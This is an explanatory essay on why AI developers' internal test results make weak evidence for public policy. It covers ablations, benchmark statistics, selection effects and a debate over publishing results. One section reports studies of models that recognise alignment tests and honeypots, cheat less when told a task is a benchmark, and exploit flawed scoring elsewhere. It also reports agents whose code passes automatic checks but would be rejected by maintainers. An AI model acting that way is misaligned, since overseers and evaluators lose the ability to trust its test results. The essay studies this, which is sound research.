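# Why AI Developers' Internal Test Results Rarely Serve as Evidence for Public Policy

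## How developers test models during training, and what policymakers need from evidence

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it by running a very large amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, while an algorithm changes those numbers to improve the predictions. A training project takes weeks or months and involves hundreds of decisions, such as which websites to train on, whether to adopt a new design, and which of several versions to keep. Developers make most of these decisions by running a quick test and acting on the result.

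*Internal iteration evidence* consists of test results that a developer produces quickly during training to decide what to do next, not to convince outsiders. Regulators, legislators and outside scientists often want to use these results because the developer usually learns what a model can do before anyone else does. They rarely can, because they need *citable evidence*, which is documented well enough for an outsider to identify it, judge it and rely on it in a public decision.

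The companies with the strongest models publish little about their day-to-day testing, so the best accounts come from more open groups. In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, describes how it trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, describes how it trained a model ten times that size. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, covers a model with about a trillion parameters.

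### Small comparison runs

Training a full-size model is too expensive a way to try out ideas, so developers try them on small models first. Their standard tool is the *ablation*, which compares training runs that differ in one ingredient to see what that ingredient contributes. Hugging Face ran more than a hundred ablations for SmolLM3. The usual one trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and took about a day and a half on eight chips. The final model was trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team changed one thing per run because nobody can tell which of two simultaneous changes helped. Even so, the ablations used 115,200 chip-hours in total, compared with 276,480 for the main run.

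The first number engineers look at is the *pretraining loss*, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. (A base model has learned to predict text and nothing else yet.) At each token, one takes the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, takes its logarithm, and averages over the N tokens of the text with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

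A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a one-in-four chance would have a loss of 1.39. Raising that chance to one in two would reduce the loss to 0.69.

Measuring loss takes little compute, but the results can be misleading. Hugging Face points out that a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because the next token is easier to guess in Wikipedia text, so the lower loss doesn't mean the model is more capable. Developers also can't directly compare the losses of two models that split text into tokens differently.

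Developers therefore add benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. An *internal benchmark* is one that a developer builds and keeps for its own use. Microsoft AI has nearly 40, built from sources such as private company code, conversations between testers and earlier models, and problems commissioned from vendors. It scores them by loss on the reference text, partly because small models often can't yet handle a multiple-choice format. It then combines the results into one number, in which coding counts for 50 percent, science and engineering for 17.5, mathematics for 17.5, general knowledge for 10 and other languages for 5. These weights suit a company that wants a strong coding model, but a health ministry would have picked different ones.

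Ai2 also tested the benchmarks themselves. The team scored the last 50 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of an earlier model to see how much each benchmark's scores varied between near-identical copies. *Olmo 3* reports that the team then dropped some benchmarks. On yes-or-no questions, for instance, models tended to flip between always giving the more common answer and always giving the rarer one.

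All of this assumes that small runs predict large ones. The evidence for that is fairly good, with exceptions. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion parameters on 25 data sets, with three random starting points each, and found that the ranking at a single small size is a strong baseline for predicting the ranking at the larger one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes developers routinely relying on the same assumption. To vet a new data source, they train a small model on half old mixture and half new source. Hugging Face's team drops a change that hurts a small model, but wants a longer run before accepting one that helps.

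Poor results in small or early tests can also be misleading. Microsoft AI compared a data mix heavy in science with one heavy in code. As expected, the science mix did better on a science test at small scale, and it also led early in training at larger scale. But midway through a run of about 20 trillion tokens, the code mix overtook it and finished ahead on the science test. The team suspects the cause was two science sources of high quality but little variety, which made up 11.8 percent of one mix and 0.3 percent of the other. A small model would have learned a lot from them, but a large model would have learned little that was new.

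### One ablation in detail

Developers never publish most of their ablations. Patel and Han published one in September 2026 that shows how much work a careful ablation takes. They asked how much of the progress in pretraining since 2019 came from better data and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public data set. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the data sets from OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to) to the far larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. They then trained a small model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and data set.

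The researchers scored the models on a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because the data differed from run to run and loss on a fixed text would not have been a fair comparison. They calculated the efficiency gain by dividing the computation the old version needed to reach a certain score by the computation the new version needed. A gain of 2 means reaching the same score with half the computation. At a budget of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, changing the data brought a 12.0-fold gain and changing the model recipe brought a 3.7-fold gain.

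They kept the tokens and the context length the same throughout, tuned the learning rate (how far each training step shifts the parameters), and repeated the runs behind their scaling curves from at least three random starting points. They ran each pair in the 49-pair grid only once.

The two figures still hold only within narrow limits, most of which Patel and Han acknowledge. Their largest computing budget was roughly a forty-thousandth of what was used to train OLMo 2 13B, a mid-sized model, based on the figure in *Olmo 3*. Many changes to model design since 2019 are meant to keep huge training runs from breaking down, so they do little for a tiny run. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which has more capacity to absorb mediocre text. The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a broad collection that includes patents and legal opinions,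 did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, possibly because the ten tests reward familiarity with ordinary English prose.

Multiplying the two gains also gives the wrong total. The product is 44-fold, but the 2025 recipe on the 2025 data beat the 2019 recipe and data by about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. A legislator who quoted the 12.0-fold gain to argue for regulating data before chips would be relying on results from models far smaller than any the law is likely to cover.

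### Pretraining

Once the team has settled on a recipe, it starts *pretraining*, the long run in which the model learns to predict text. This stage took about 47 of the 56 days Ai2 spent on its 32-billion-parameter model. Few choices remain during the run, and engineers use the quick checks mostly to detect problems. They watch the loss for sudden spikes, which can point to faulty hardware or a bad batch of data, and score checkpoints as they appear.

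Some faults only show up during the full training run. Hugging Face had to restart training SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens because of a bug in the code that splits a model across several chips. The earlier test runs used 1-billion-parameter models that fit on a single chip, so they had never used that code.

Ai2 again had choices to make near the end of training. It ran the last part twice in parallel on its best data, merged the resulting models, tested them and decided which checkpoints to keep. According to *Olmo 3*, all of this, including the training, took about a day and a half.

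### Post-training

A base model continues text and makes a poor assistant. In *post-training*, the developer shows it examples of good answers, then rewards it for producing better ones. These runs are short, so teams repeat them with small variations. Ai2 trained four versions side by side for 36 hours, varying only the learning rate, then spent about twelve hours testing, merging and confirming a checkpoint.

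Internal benchmarks at this stage often test for one specific problem. Hugging Face wanted a model that could switch step-by-step reasoning on and off mid-conversation. No existing test was suitable, so the team adapted one, found that the model failed after the first exchange, and created new training data to fix the problem. Other tests came late, including one for long documents that was ready only a few days before release.

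Developers also use the *vibe check*, an informal judgement of a model by staff who have spent time using it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which analyses 40 public comparisons of models, breaks the practice down into single cases in which someone tries a specific input and judges the answer by a qualitative criterion such as clarity. A vibe check caught the worst data bug reported in SmolLM3's post-training. The benchmark scores looked fine, but when staff asked the model to talk like a pirate, it didn't. A programming error had removed the instructions that set the model's role from every training example. Fixing the error changed none of the scores, so Hugging Face was unlikely to find it through benchmarks alone.

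An *A/B test* resembles a vibe check but is more systematic. People see answers from two versions of a model and say which they prefer, and the developer tallies their choices. Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, says in the 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that labs reserve such tests for qualities that benchmarks cannot measure.

### Choosing a release candidate

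Developers' last decision is which checkpoint to release, and according to Lambert, they base it on benchmark scores, as they do all their earlier decisions. A lab works to raise its scores on about 50 priority tests, then reports its results on some or all of the public ones.

That habit produces a *selection effect*, an upward bias in the score that the developer used to choose a checkpoint. The highest-scoring checkpoint was probably a bit lucky on that test as well as good. The usual remedy is a *held-out test*, which the developer does not use to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Ai2 set aside four benchmarks for this purpose and did not run Olmo 3 on them before release.

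Some developers also commission a larger A/B test of the finished model. Microsoft AI had raters from an outside vendor compare its model's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,276 tasks. Microsoft's model won 49 percent of the comparisons and lost 45 percent. Developers intend these results for readers outside the company. Many include them in a *system card* (also called a model card or model report), the document they publish with a model to report its testing.

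### A decision in one afternoon

Little of the earlier work reaches such a document, as a fictional example shows. A team trains a small model on each of two candidate data mixes, A and B, and gives both models a private test of 200 questions. The model trained on A gets 140 right and the one trained on B gets 148. Two engineers chat with both models for a while and prefer the one trained on B.

The team adopts B the same afternoon. Someone posts a three-line message in a chat channel saying that B beat A by 148 to 140, the two engineers liked it better, and the next run will use it. The message omits which checkpoints the team tested and how it asked the questions.

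This is a reasonable way to work. The team had to use one mix or the other, and everything it knew pointed to B. Chance could easily produce a gap of eight questions, but if the mixes are equal, the team loses nothing by choosing B. If B turns out worse, a later run may well reveal it. Another week of testing would have delayed the next ten decisions.

### What a public decision needs

Suppose a regulator hears about the 148 and wants to use it to decide whether the company's product is good enough, or too risky, for some purpose.

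| | Engineer choosing a data mix | Policymaker making a public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the claim | A small model or a checkpoint | The released system |
| Standard | Better than the alternative | Above or below a stated threshold |
| Comparison | Two versions from one team | Products of several companies |
| Record | A message that colleagues understand | A record that outsiders can check |
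| Likely critics | Colleagues with the same goal | Parties who gain or lose by the outcome |

The small model that scored 148 will never reach a customer. Customers get a much larger model after post-training, usually inside a product with its own instructions, tools and filters. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, object even to published benchmarks on this ground, because a fixed set of questions misses how people use a system. They point to US federal rules that require more. A 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deployment, to document its purpose, expected benefit and risks, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. These rules apply to agencies that use AI, not to its developers, but they give a fair idea of what a government wants to know before it relies on a system.

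The score also lacks a threshold. The engineers needed to know that 148 was higher than 140. They had no reason to ask whether 74 percent is a lot, or what a person could do with 74 percent of the answers. Policymakers writing a rule have to set a threshold and justify it, preferably before anyone has seen the results.

Companies' results are hard to compare, even when they all use the same public test. Scores depend heavily on *elicitation*, the effort put into prompts, tools and tuning to get a model's best performance on a test. In an extreme case that Lambert cites, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent in a puzzle environment on its own and 97.1 percent inside software that someone had written by hand to support it. Companies also use their own prompts, often undisclosed, and don't reveal which public tests they trained towards. Lambert would treat a gap of about one point between two press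 releases as noise. A private test that only one company has is even less useful to a regulator who has to treat five companies alike.

If the only record of a test is three lines in a chat channel, nobody outside the team can repeat the test or even establish which model was tested. One way around this is *third-party evaluation*, meaning testing or review by a body that did not build the model. This requires access, which isn't guaranteed. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence for an AI product with a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The federal memorandum, by contrast, calls for a reviewer within the agency but independent of the project to check each impact assessment.

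Public decisions also have opponents. A company that stands to lose sales under a new rule can pay experts to ask who wrote the 200 questions, how many other mixes the team tried, whether the two engineers knew which model was which, and whether anyone would have mentioned the test if B had lost. A rival or campaign group on the other side might ask the same questions because it suspects the developer chose a flattering test. The fictional team has no answers ready because its colleagues had no reason to ask.

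## The view that an internal score supports only the choice it was made for

Measurement researchers describe the gap between engineers and policymakers in statistical terms. To them, a test of a language model is an experiment, and its score is an estimate with some error. How much error is tolerable depends on how the estimate will be used. The fictional team had good grounds for choosing mix B after scores of 148 and 140, but on this view the scores support very little beyond that choice.

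### What a standard error covers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the basic treatment. Miller, who works at Anthropic, observes that developers usually print the highest score in bold without necessarily checking whether chance could explain the lead. The remedy starts by imagining that the questions in a test are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. People usually want to know how the model would do on the whole pool. The sample may happen to be a little easier or harder for the model, and the *standard error* is the typical size of the resulting mistake. If the model gets a share p of n right-or-wrong questions correct:

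standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The model trained on mix A answered 70 percent of 200 questions correctly, so the standard error of its score is 3.24 points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 64 to 76 percent. The other model's score of 74 percent falls within that interval.

Someone who cares only about these 200 questions can ignore part of that error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the broader universe of similar questions. The researchers tested 22 leading models on three common benchmarks. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary, two models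 can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that reports a single percentage often doesn't make clear which it means.

The NIST researchers also fitted a statistical model that estimates a difficulty for every question and an ability for every language model. It gives narrower intervals than a plain average but requires more assumptions. It can also be used to find differences that don't show up in an average. A group of models scored roughly 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on a test of logical fallacies. On the table problems, they were fairly consistent on any one question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the fallacies, results varied more when a model was given the same question again. A regulator who wants a product to give the same answer twice would need to know about this difference and couldn't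 learn it from the average scores.

### The 200 questions, one by one

The team's two models answered the same questions, so an analyst can compare them question by question. Suppose the answers came out like this:

| | B's model right | B's model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A's model right** | 124 | 16 |
| **A's model wrong** | 24 | 36 |

The 160 questions on which both models succeeded or both failed don't help to separate them. The whole lead comes from the other 40, which split 24 to 16. To get the standard error of the lead, score each question +1 if only B's model got it right, −1 if only A's did, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.04, or 4 points. The variance of these 200 numbers is 0.1994, and so:

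paired standard error = √(0.1994 / 200) = 0.0316, or about 3.2 points

The lead is therefore 1.27 standard errors. If the team began with a flat prior, meaning it considered every possible gap in either direction equally likely, the probability that B's model is really better is now about 90 percent. The 95 percent interval for the lead runs from −2.2 to 10.2 points, which includes zero, so the result falls short of the usual standard for a published claim.

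Miller recommends this paired method because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and pairing cancels out that shared difficulty. Treating the scores as unrelated would give a standard error of 4.5 points and a probability of only 81 percent. But pairing requires the individual answers, and the message in the chat channel gave only the totals, so an outsider who read it could not do the paired calculation.

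Adding questions would narrow the interval, which would just exclude zero at about 480 questions if the lead stayed at 4 points. To have a four-in-five chance of reaching that standard if the true gap is 4 points, a team would need about 980 questions, and few engineers would write the extra 780 for a decision they make in an afternoon.

Even the 90 percent rests on generous assumptions, one of which is that the questions are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but raised it by only 10 percent on RACE-H, another reading test. If the team's 200 questions came in groups of four, and the model got each group either all right or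 all wrong, the standard error would double and the 90 percent would drop to about 74 percent.

Models also choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, notes that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, though with diminishing returns. In an example from Miller, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds.

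The team trained one model on each mix, and the formula leaves out random variation between training runs. When Magnusson and colleagues repeated their billion-parameter runs with a different random starting point and data order, the scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some data sets. Adding that much variation to both of the team's models raises the standard error of the lead to 4.2 points and lowers the probability to about 83 percent.

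Published error bars also seem to leave out much of the uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical testing software are 40 to 60 percent too small. At that rate, a reported standard error of 3.2 points should be about 5 to 8 points.

### Why engineers and governments set different bars

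The engineers were still right to act. Call the probability that B is better p, the cost of acting on that claim when it is false F, and the cost of ignoring it when it is true M. Acting is cheaper on average when

p > F / (F + M)

For the team, using B when A is better is as bad as using A when B is better. F therefore equals M, and the team should pick B if the probability that B is better is above 50 percent. Both 90 and 83 percent exceed that threshold. Averaged over the possible values of the true gap, picking B loses only about 0.15 points compared with knowing which mix is better, so a week of testing could recover at most that much.

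Requiring a 95 percent probability that a claim is true makes sense if acting on a false claim does 19 times as much harm as ignoring a true one. The usual scientific test, which requires a 95 percent interval to exclude zero, is stricter. Under a flat prior, it corresponds to a probability of at least 97.5 percent, which implies a ratio of 39.

Regulators rarely calculate such ratios, and 95 percent is largely a convention, but it reflects a real difference in the consequences of being wrong. The team can go back to mix A at the next run. Other people rely on a public claim in rules, contracts and research, so withdrawing it is slow and expensive. The formula puts the threshold below 50 percent when ignoring a true warning would do more harm than acting on a false one.

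### Picking the winner inflates its score

So far the team has made one comparison. A real project makes hundreds, and what reaches the public is usually a winner's score.

Suppose a team has 20 checkpoints that would each score 70 percent on the whole pool of questions. On a test of 200 questions, their scores vary around 70 percent by chance, with a standard error of 3.24 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 scores averages 1.87 standard errors above 70 percent. If the team picks the top scorer, it will typically report about 76 percent for a model that would score 70 percent on the whole pool.

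The independence assumption is too harsh if the checkpoints all answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises every score, and that can't affect which checkpoint wins. To allow for this, split the error of checkpoint i into a part u that all the checkpoints share and a part vᵢ of its own:

errorᵢ = σ × (√ρ × u + √(1 − ρ) × vᵢ)

Here σ is the standard error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints. Both u and vᵢ average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The shared part averages out, so choosing the maximum inflates only the checkpoint's own part:

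expected excess = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

where m is the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard bell curve. The answers of the team's two models correlate at 0.51, so 0.5 is a reasonable value for ρ. With 20 checkpoints, the excess is then about 4.3 points, slightly more than the lead that decided between mixes A and B.

| Checkpoints compared | m | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if errors correlate at 0.5 |
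|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.8 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.1 points | 5.7 points |

Real checkpoints differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer brings a real gain as well as an illusory one. If true quality varies among the checkpoints as much as the independent errors in their scores do, half of the top scorer's lead over the average is real. Taking the top scorer is still the best choice the team can make, but its score overstates its quality, and a held-out test would correct this.

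Errors among neighbouring checkpoints of one run are smaller but still present. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of billion-parameter models. A developer who quoted the best of the 30 scores would overstate the typical one by roughly 0.8 points.

### When small runs mislead

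The 90 percent was the probability that B made the better small model, but the team was choosing data for a large one. Two studies led by Ai2 researchers measured how often the data that makes the better small model also makes the better large one.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models in 14 sizes, using 25 data sets. For every pair of data sets, they checked whether the one that produced the better model at a small size also did so at a billion parameters. With small models of 150 million parameters, this was true of about 80 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Methods that fit a curve to results at several sizes and extend it to the target size did no better for the same amount of computation.

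The 80 percent figure is an average over ten multiple-choice tests, and results differed widely between them. ARC Easy, a simpler set of science questions, gave good predictions even from tiny models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was useless for prediction until the researchers looked at partly trained models of the full target size.

Heineman and colleagues explained much of the difference with two quantities. *Signal* is the spread between the best and worst models on a benchmark, and *noise* is how much one model's score varies between its last few checkpoints. They divided both by the average score to make benchmarks with different scales comparable. Neither quantity predicted much alone, but the ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of correct decisions. They also tried replacing right-or-wrong scores with a measure of how much probability the model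 assigned to the correct answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which the data that did better with a 150-million-parameter model also did better with a billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Scored right or wrong | Scored by probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93% | 93% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74% | 96% |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 55% | 80% |
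| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46% | 77% |

On GSM8K, the usual way of scoring gave slightly worse decisions than a coin flip, because small models solve so few of the problems that their ranking is mostly luck. The probability-based score can show that a model has come closer to the right answer without reaching it, and it gave better decisions on 90 percent of the benchmarks. A shorter test was sometimes better. Sixteen well-chosen subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, gave more reliable decisions than the whole exam.

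Developers have since adopted some of this advice, including pruned benchmarks for Olmo 3 and loss-based scores at Microsoft AI. Models have also grown since the ranking experiments, which stopped at a billion parameters. Microsoft's model has about a thousand times as many. Its science-heavy data mix lost an early lead, which shows that rankings can still reverse at sizes Ai2 never tested. Only the large developers could say how often this happens.

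### Private attempts at a public score

Selection also affects scores that outsiders produce. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions in private and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The study found no private models from academic labs.

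To see how much repeated entries help, the team entered two identical copies of one of its own models without telling the site. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, received 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between identical copies could easily be due to chance, because each rating had a margin of about 20 points either way. A company that may choose between the two ratings benefits from that chance. If the margins are ordinary 95 percent intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be rated roughly 22 points too high. Ratings of versions that really differ would spread further, but some of the winner's lead would then be real.

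Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Because these figures are inconsistent, the experiment with identical copies is better evidence. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They disclose this, and the experiment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the site.

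The study matters for internal results because outsiders could collect some evidence from Chatbot Arena, whereas nobody outside a company can count how many checkpoints it compared on a private test.

### Training for the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without leaking any answers, by giving the model practice with the same type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time developers began to describe such practices in their reports. With computation held equal, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

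The researchers then gave all 56 models the same extra training on relevant questions from sources other than the tests, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that was not statistically significant. The extra training helped the older models a lot but made little difference to the newer ones, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

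To test this explanation, the team compared two groups of older models and gave only one the extra training. That group scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the gap between older and newer models. A further round of training for both groups again removed the difference. Newer models also had no advantage on two other tests until the team rewrote them in MMLU's multiple-choice format. This suggests that newer models had become better at the format, not that they had memorised MMLU's answers.

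One could object that 600,000 mathematics problems teach mathematics, so the extra training might have hidden real differences in skill as well as differences in practice. The experiment with older models weakens this objection but can't rule it out. The researchers argue that a comparison between models with unequal practice also measures the practice, though they do not regard practice as cheating.

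Ordinary development can create the same imbalance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe a subtle form of training on the test task, in which a developer chooses its training data through ablations scored on benchmarks, as Google did for its Gemma models and Meta did for Llama 3. The fictional team did this too, and each time it kept the data mix that scored higher on its 200 questions, the next model got slightly more practice for them.

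The study stopped at models from 2024, so it doesn't show that later progress is an illusion. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates how long the tasks that models can complete would take a skilled person. By January 2026, METR's estimate had grown about sixfold in nine months, and familiarity with a test format could hardly explain all of that growth.

However, scores have continued to overstate usefulness. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, reports a March 2026 study of code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the test's automatic checks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a testing programme that keeps its questions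 hidden from developers. This stops answers from leaking into the training data, but a developer can still train a model on questions of the same kind.

### Tests that models recognise

An *alignment test* checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for instance whether it cheats when cheating would be easy. A model that recognises such a test can pass by behaving well only until the test ends, and training that rewards good results on these tests may teach it to do that. Recognising a mathematics exam doesn't help a model in the same way, because it still has to solve the problems.

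In November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to investigate 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. According to METR's summary, recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often detect that the setting looks fake or that the task is a *honeypot*, a situation built to tempt them.

A model can recognise a test without changing how it behaves. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to the start of a honeypot task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34 to 7 percent of attempts. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

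Fable 5.2 also did very well on a wider set of honeypots that peralice's group is developing, cheating about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Peralice tentatively concluded that, outside recognisable honeypots, Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. This work took a couple of days and covered only a handful of tasks, so it can illustrate how a score improves much more than the behaviour it is meant to measure, but can't establish how common that is.

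Anthropic reported related figures in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The company used tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. It found such signs in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the test results for the awareness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses test awareness as an issue for the company's fixed tests, which OpenAI supplements with adversarial audits and with monitoring during training and use.

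Training against alignment tests does not always produce this result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that improve scores on safety benchmarks. The best methods also reduced bad behaviour on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in long simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that optimising for a test can bring wider improvement. But the agents worked with models that could be trained on one chip in about half an hour, and the problem may grow as models get better at recognising tests. A more perceptive model might also recognise the new benchmark and the simulated conversations as tests.

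### Are comparisons safer than scores?

Developers have a reasonable reply to much of this. They usually need to know whether one model beats another, rather than whether a model's score should be exactly 74 percent. Many errors affect both models equally and cancel out in the comparison. If the 200 questions are too easy, for example, both scores are too high but the lead hardly changes.

The arithmetic partly supports this view. Pairing the answers reduced the standard error of the lead from 4.5 points to 3.2. If two teams each report the best of 20 equally variable checkpoints, selection inflates both scores by the same amount, so the comparison is still fair. The comparison is unfair when one company reports the best of 27 versions and its competitor has only one.

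Thomas Kwa of METR accepts the principle but doubts that it helps much. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors because models tend to fail on the same tasks. But Kwa writes that it still makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

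The data from Heineman and colleagues show that comparisons can even be less reliable than scores. Using smaller models, they predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's score on SocialIQA to within 3 percent. Yet on the same benchmark, results from small models identified the better of two data sets only 55 percent of the time, because the data sets led to such similar scores that a small error could reverse their order. On ARC Easy, the prediction was about 5 percent off, but the choice of data was right 93 percent of the time. The two experiments used different sets of models, so the contrast is rough, but it shows that a ranking is not always easier to get right than a number.

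Unequal practice damages comparisons most of all. The 19-point lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed came from comparing models on identical tests. Some model families that looked clearly better than others also lost that advantage once every model had the same practice. Awareness of being tested has a similar effect. On peralice's honeypot, Fable 5.2 cheated 23 percentage points less often than Fable 5.1. Adding the one-sentence hint doubled the difference to 46 points because only one of the models reacted to it, though their order stayed the same.

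The reply therefore works best for an ablation inside one company, where both models answer the same questions, have had the same practice and differ in one ingredient. Even there it can fail if the ingredient is a data mix that happens to contain more exam-like text. A policymaker usually wants to compare products from different companies, or one product with a fixed threshold, and the errors are then much less likely to cancel.

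The strict view goes too far when differences are very large. METR stands by its main finding, that the length of task AI can complete doubled every six or seven months, even though its estimate for any single model is rough. The tasks behind the trend differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. Kwa points out that the slope would be almost the same whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, could manage tasks of half a second or three seconds. An internal result could support a broader claim in the same way if the effect were many times larger than all the errors combined. Developers rarely wait for an effect of that size, because a lead of a few points is enough for them to act.

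## The dispute over publishing internal results or keeping them private

An outsider could correct many of the errors described above with records such as the models' individual answers, the number of checkpoints compared and the contents of the training data. Developers have all of these records but publish few of them.

Some researchers want developers to publish far more, especially about dangerous behaviour. Developers reply that rivals, attackers and opposing lawyers also read what they publish. Many results are published only in part, as a table of scores in a system card or an outside report with passages removed. The two sides disagree most about whether partial publication is better than none.

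### Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues for publication. Cotra works with METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It responds to proposals that outside bodies should verify companies' safety promises or audit their "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). Cotra thinks these proposals come too early because most of companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify. For example, if a company writes that its safeguards keep the risk low, it is hard to name a test result that would prove the claim wrong.

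Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first. The investigators would form hypotheses about how a model might be dangerous and look for ways to test them. They would then publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they could. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could make the difficult judgements themselves.

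Cotra expects companies to learn from each other's published results. Researchers at AI companies already read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to see how others handle practical problems such as monitoring, but these documents rarely contain enough detail to copy a method. According to Cotra, people have tried sharing information privately between companies and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons, so competitors learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish.

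Publication would also let outside scientists help set safety standards. They currently struggle to contribute because they know much less than company staff. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they gain much less than employees do from faster development, so Cotra expects standards written with their help to give safety more weight. Research on benchmarks gives some support to the idea that outsiders make discoveries when they have access to the material they need. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, for example, needed models they could train further.

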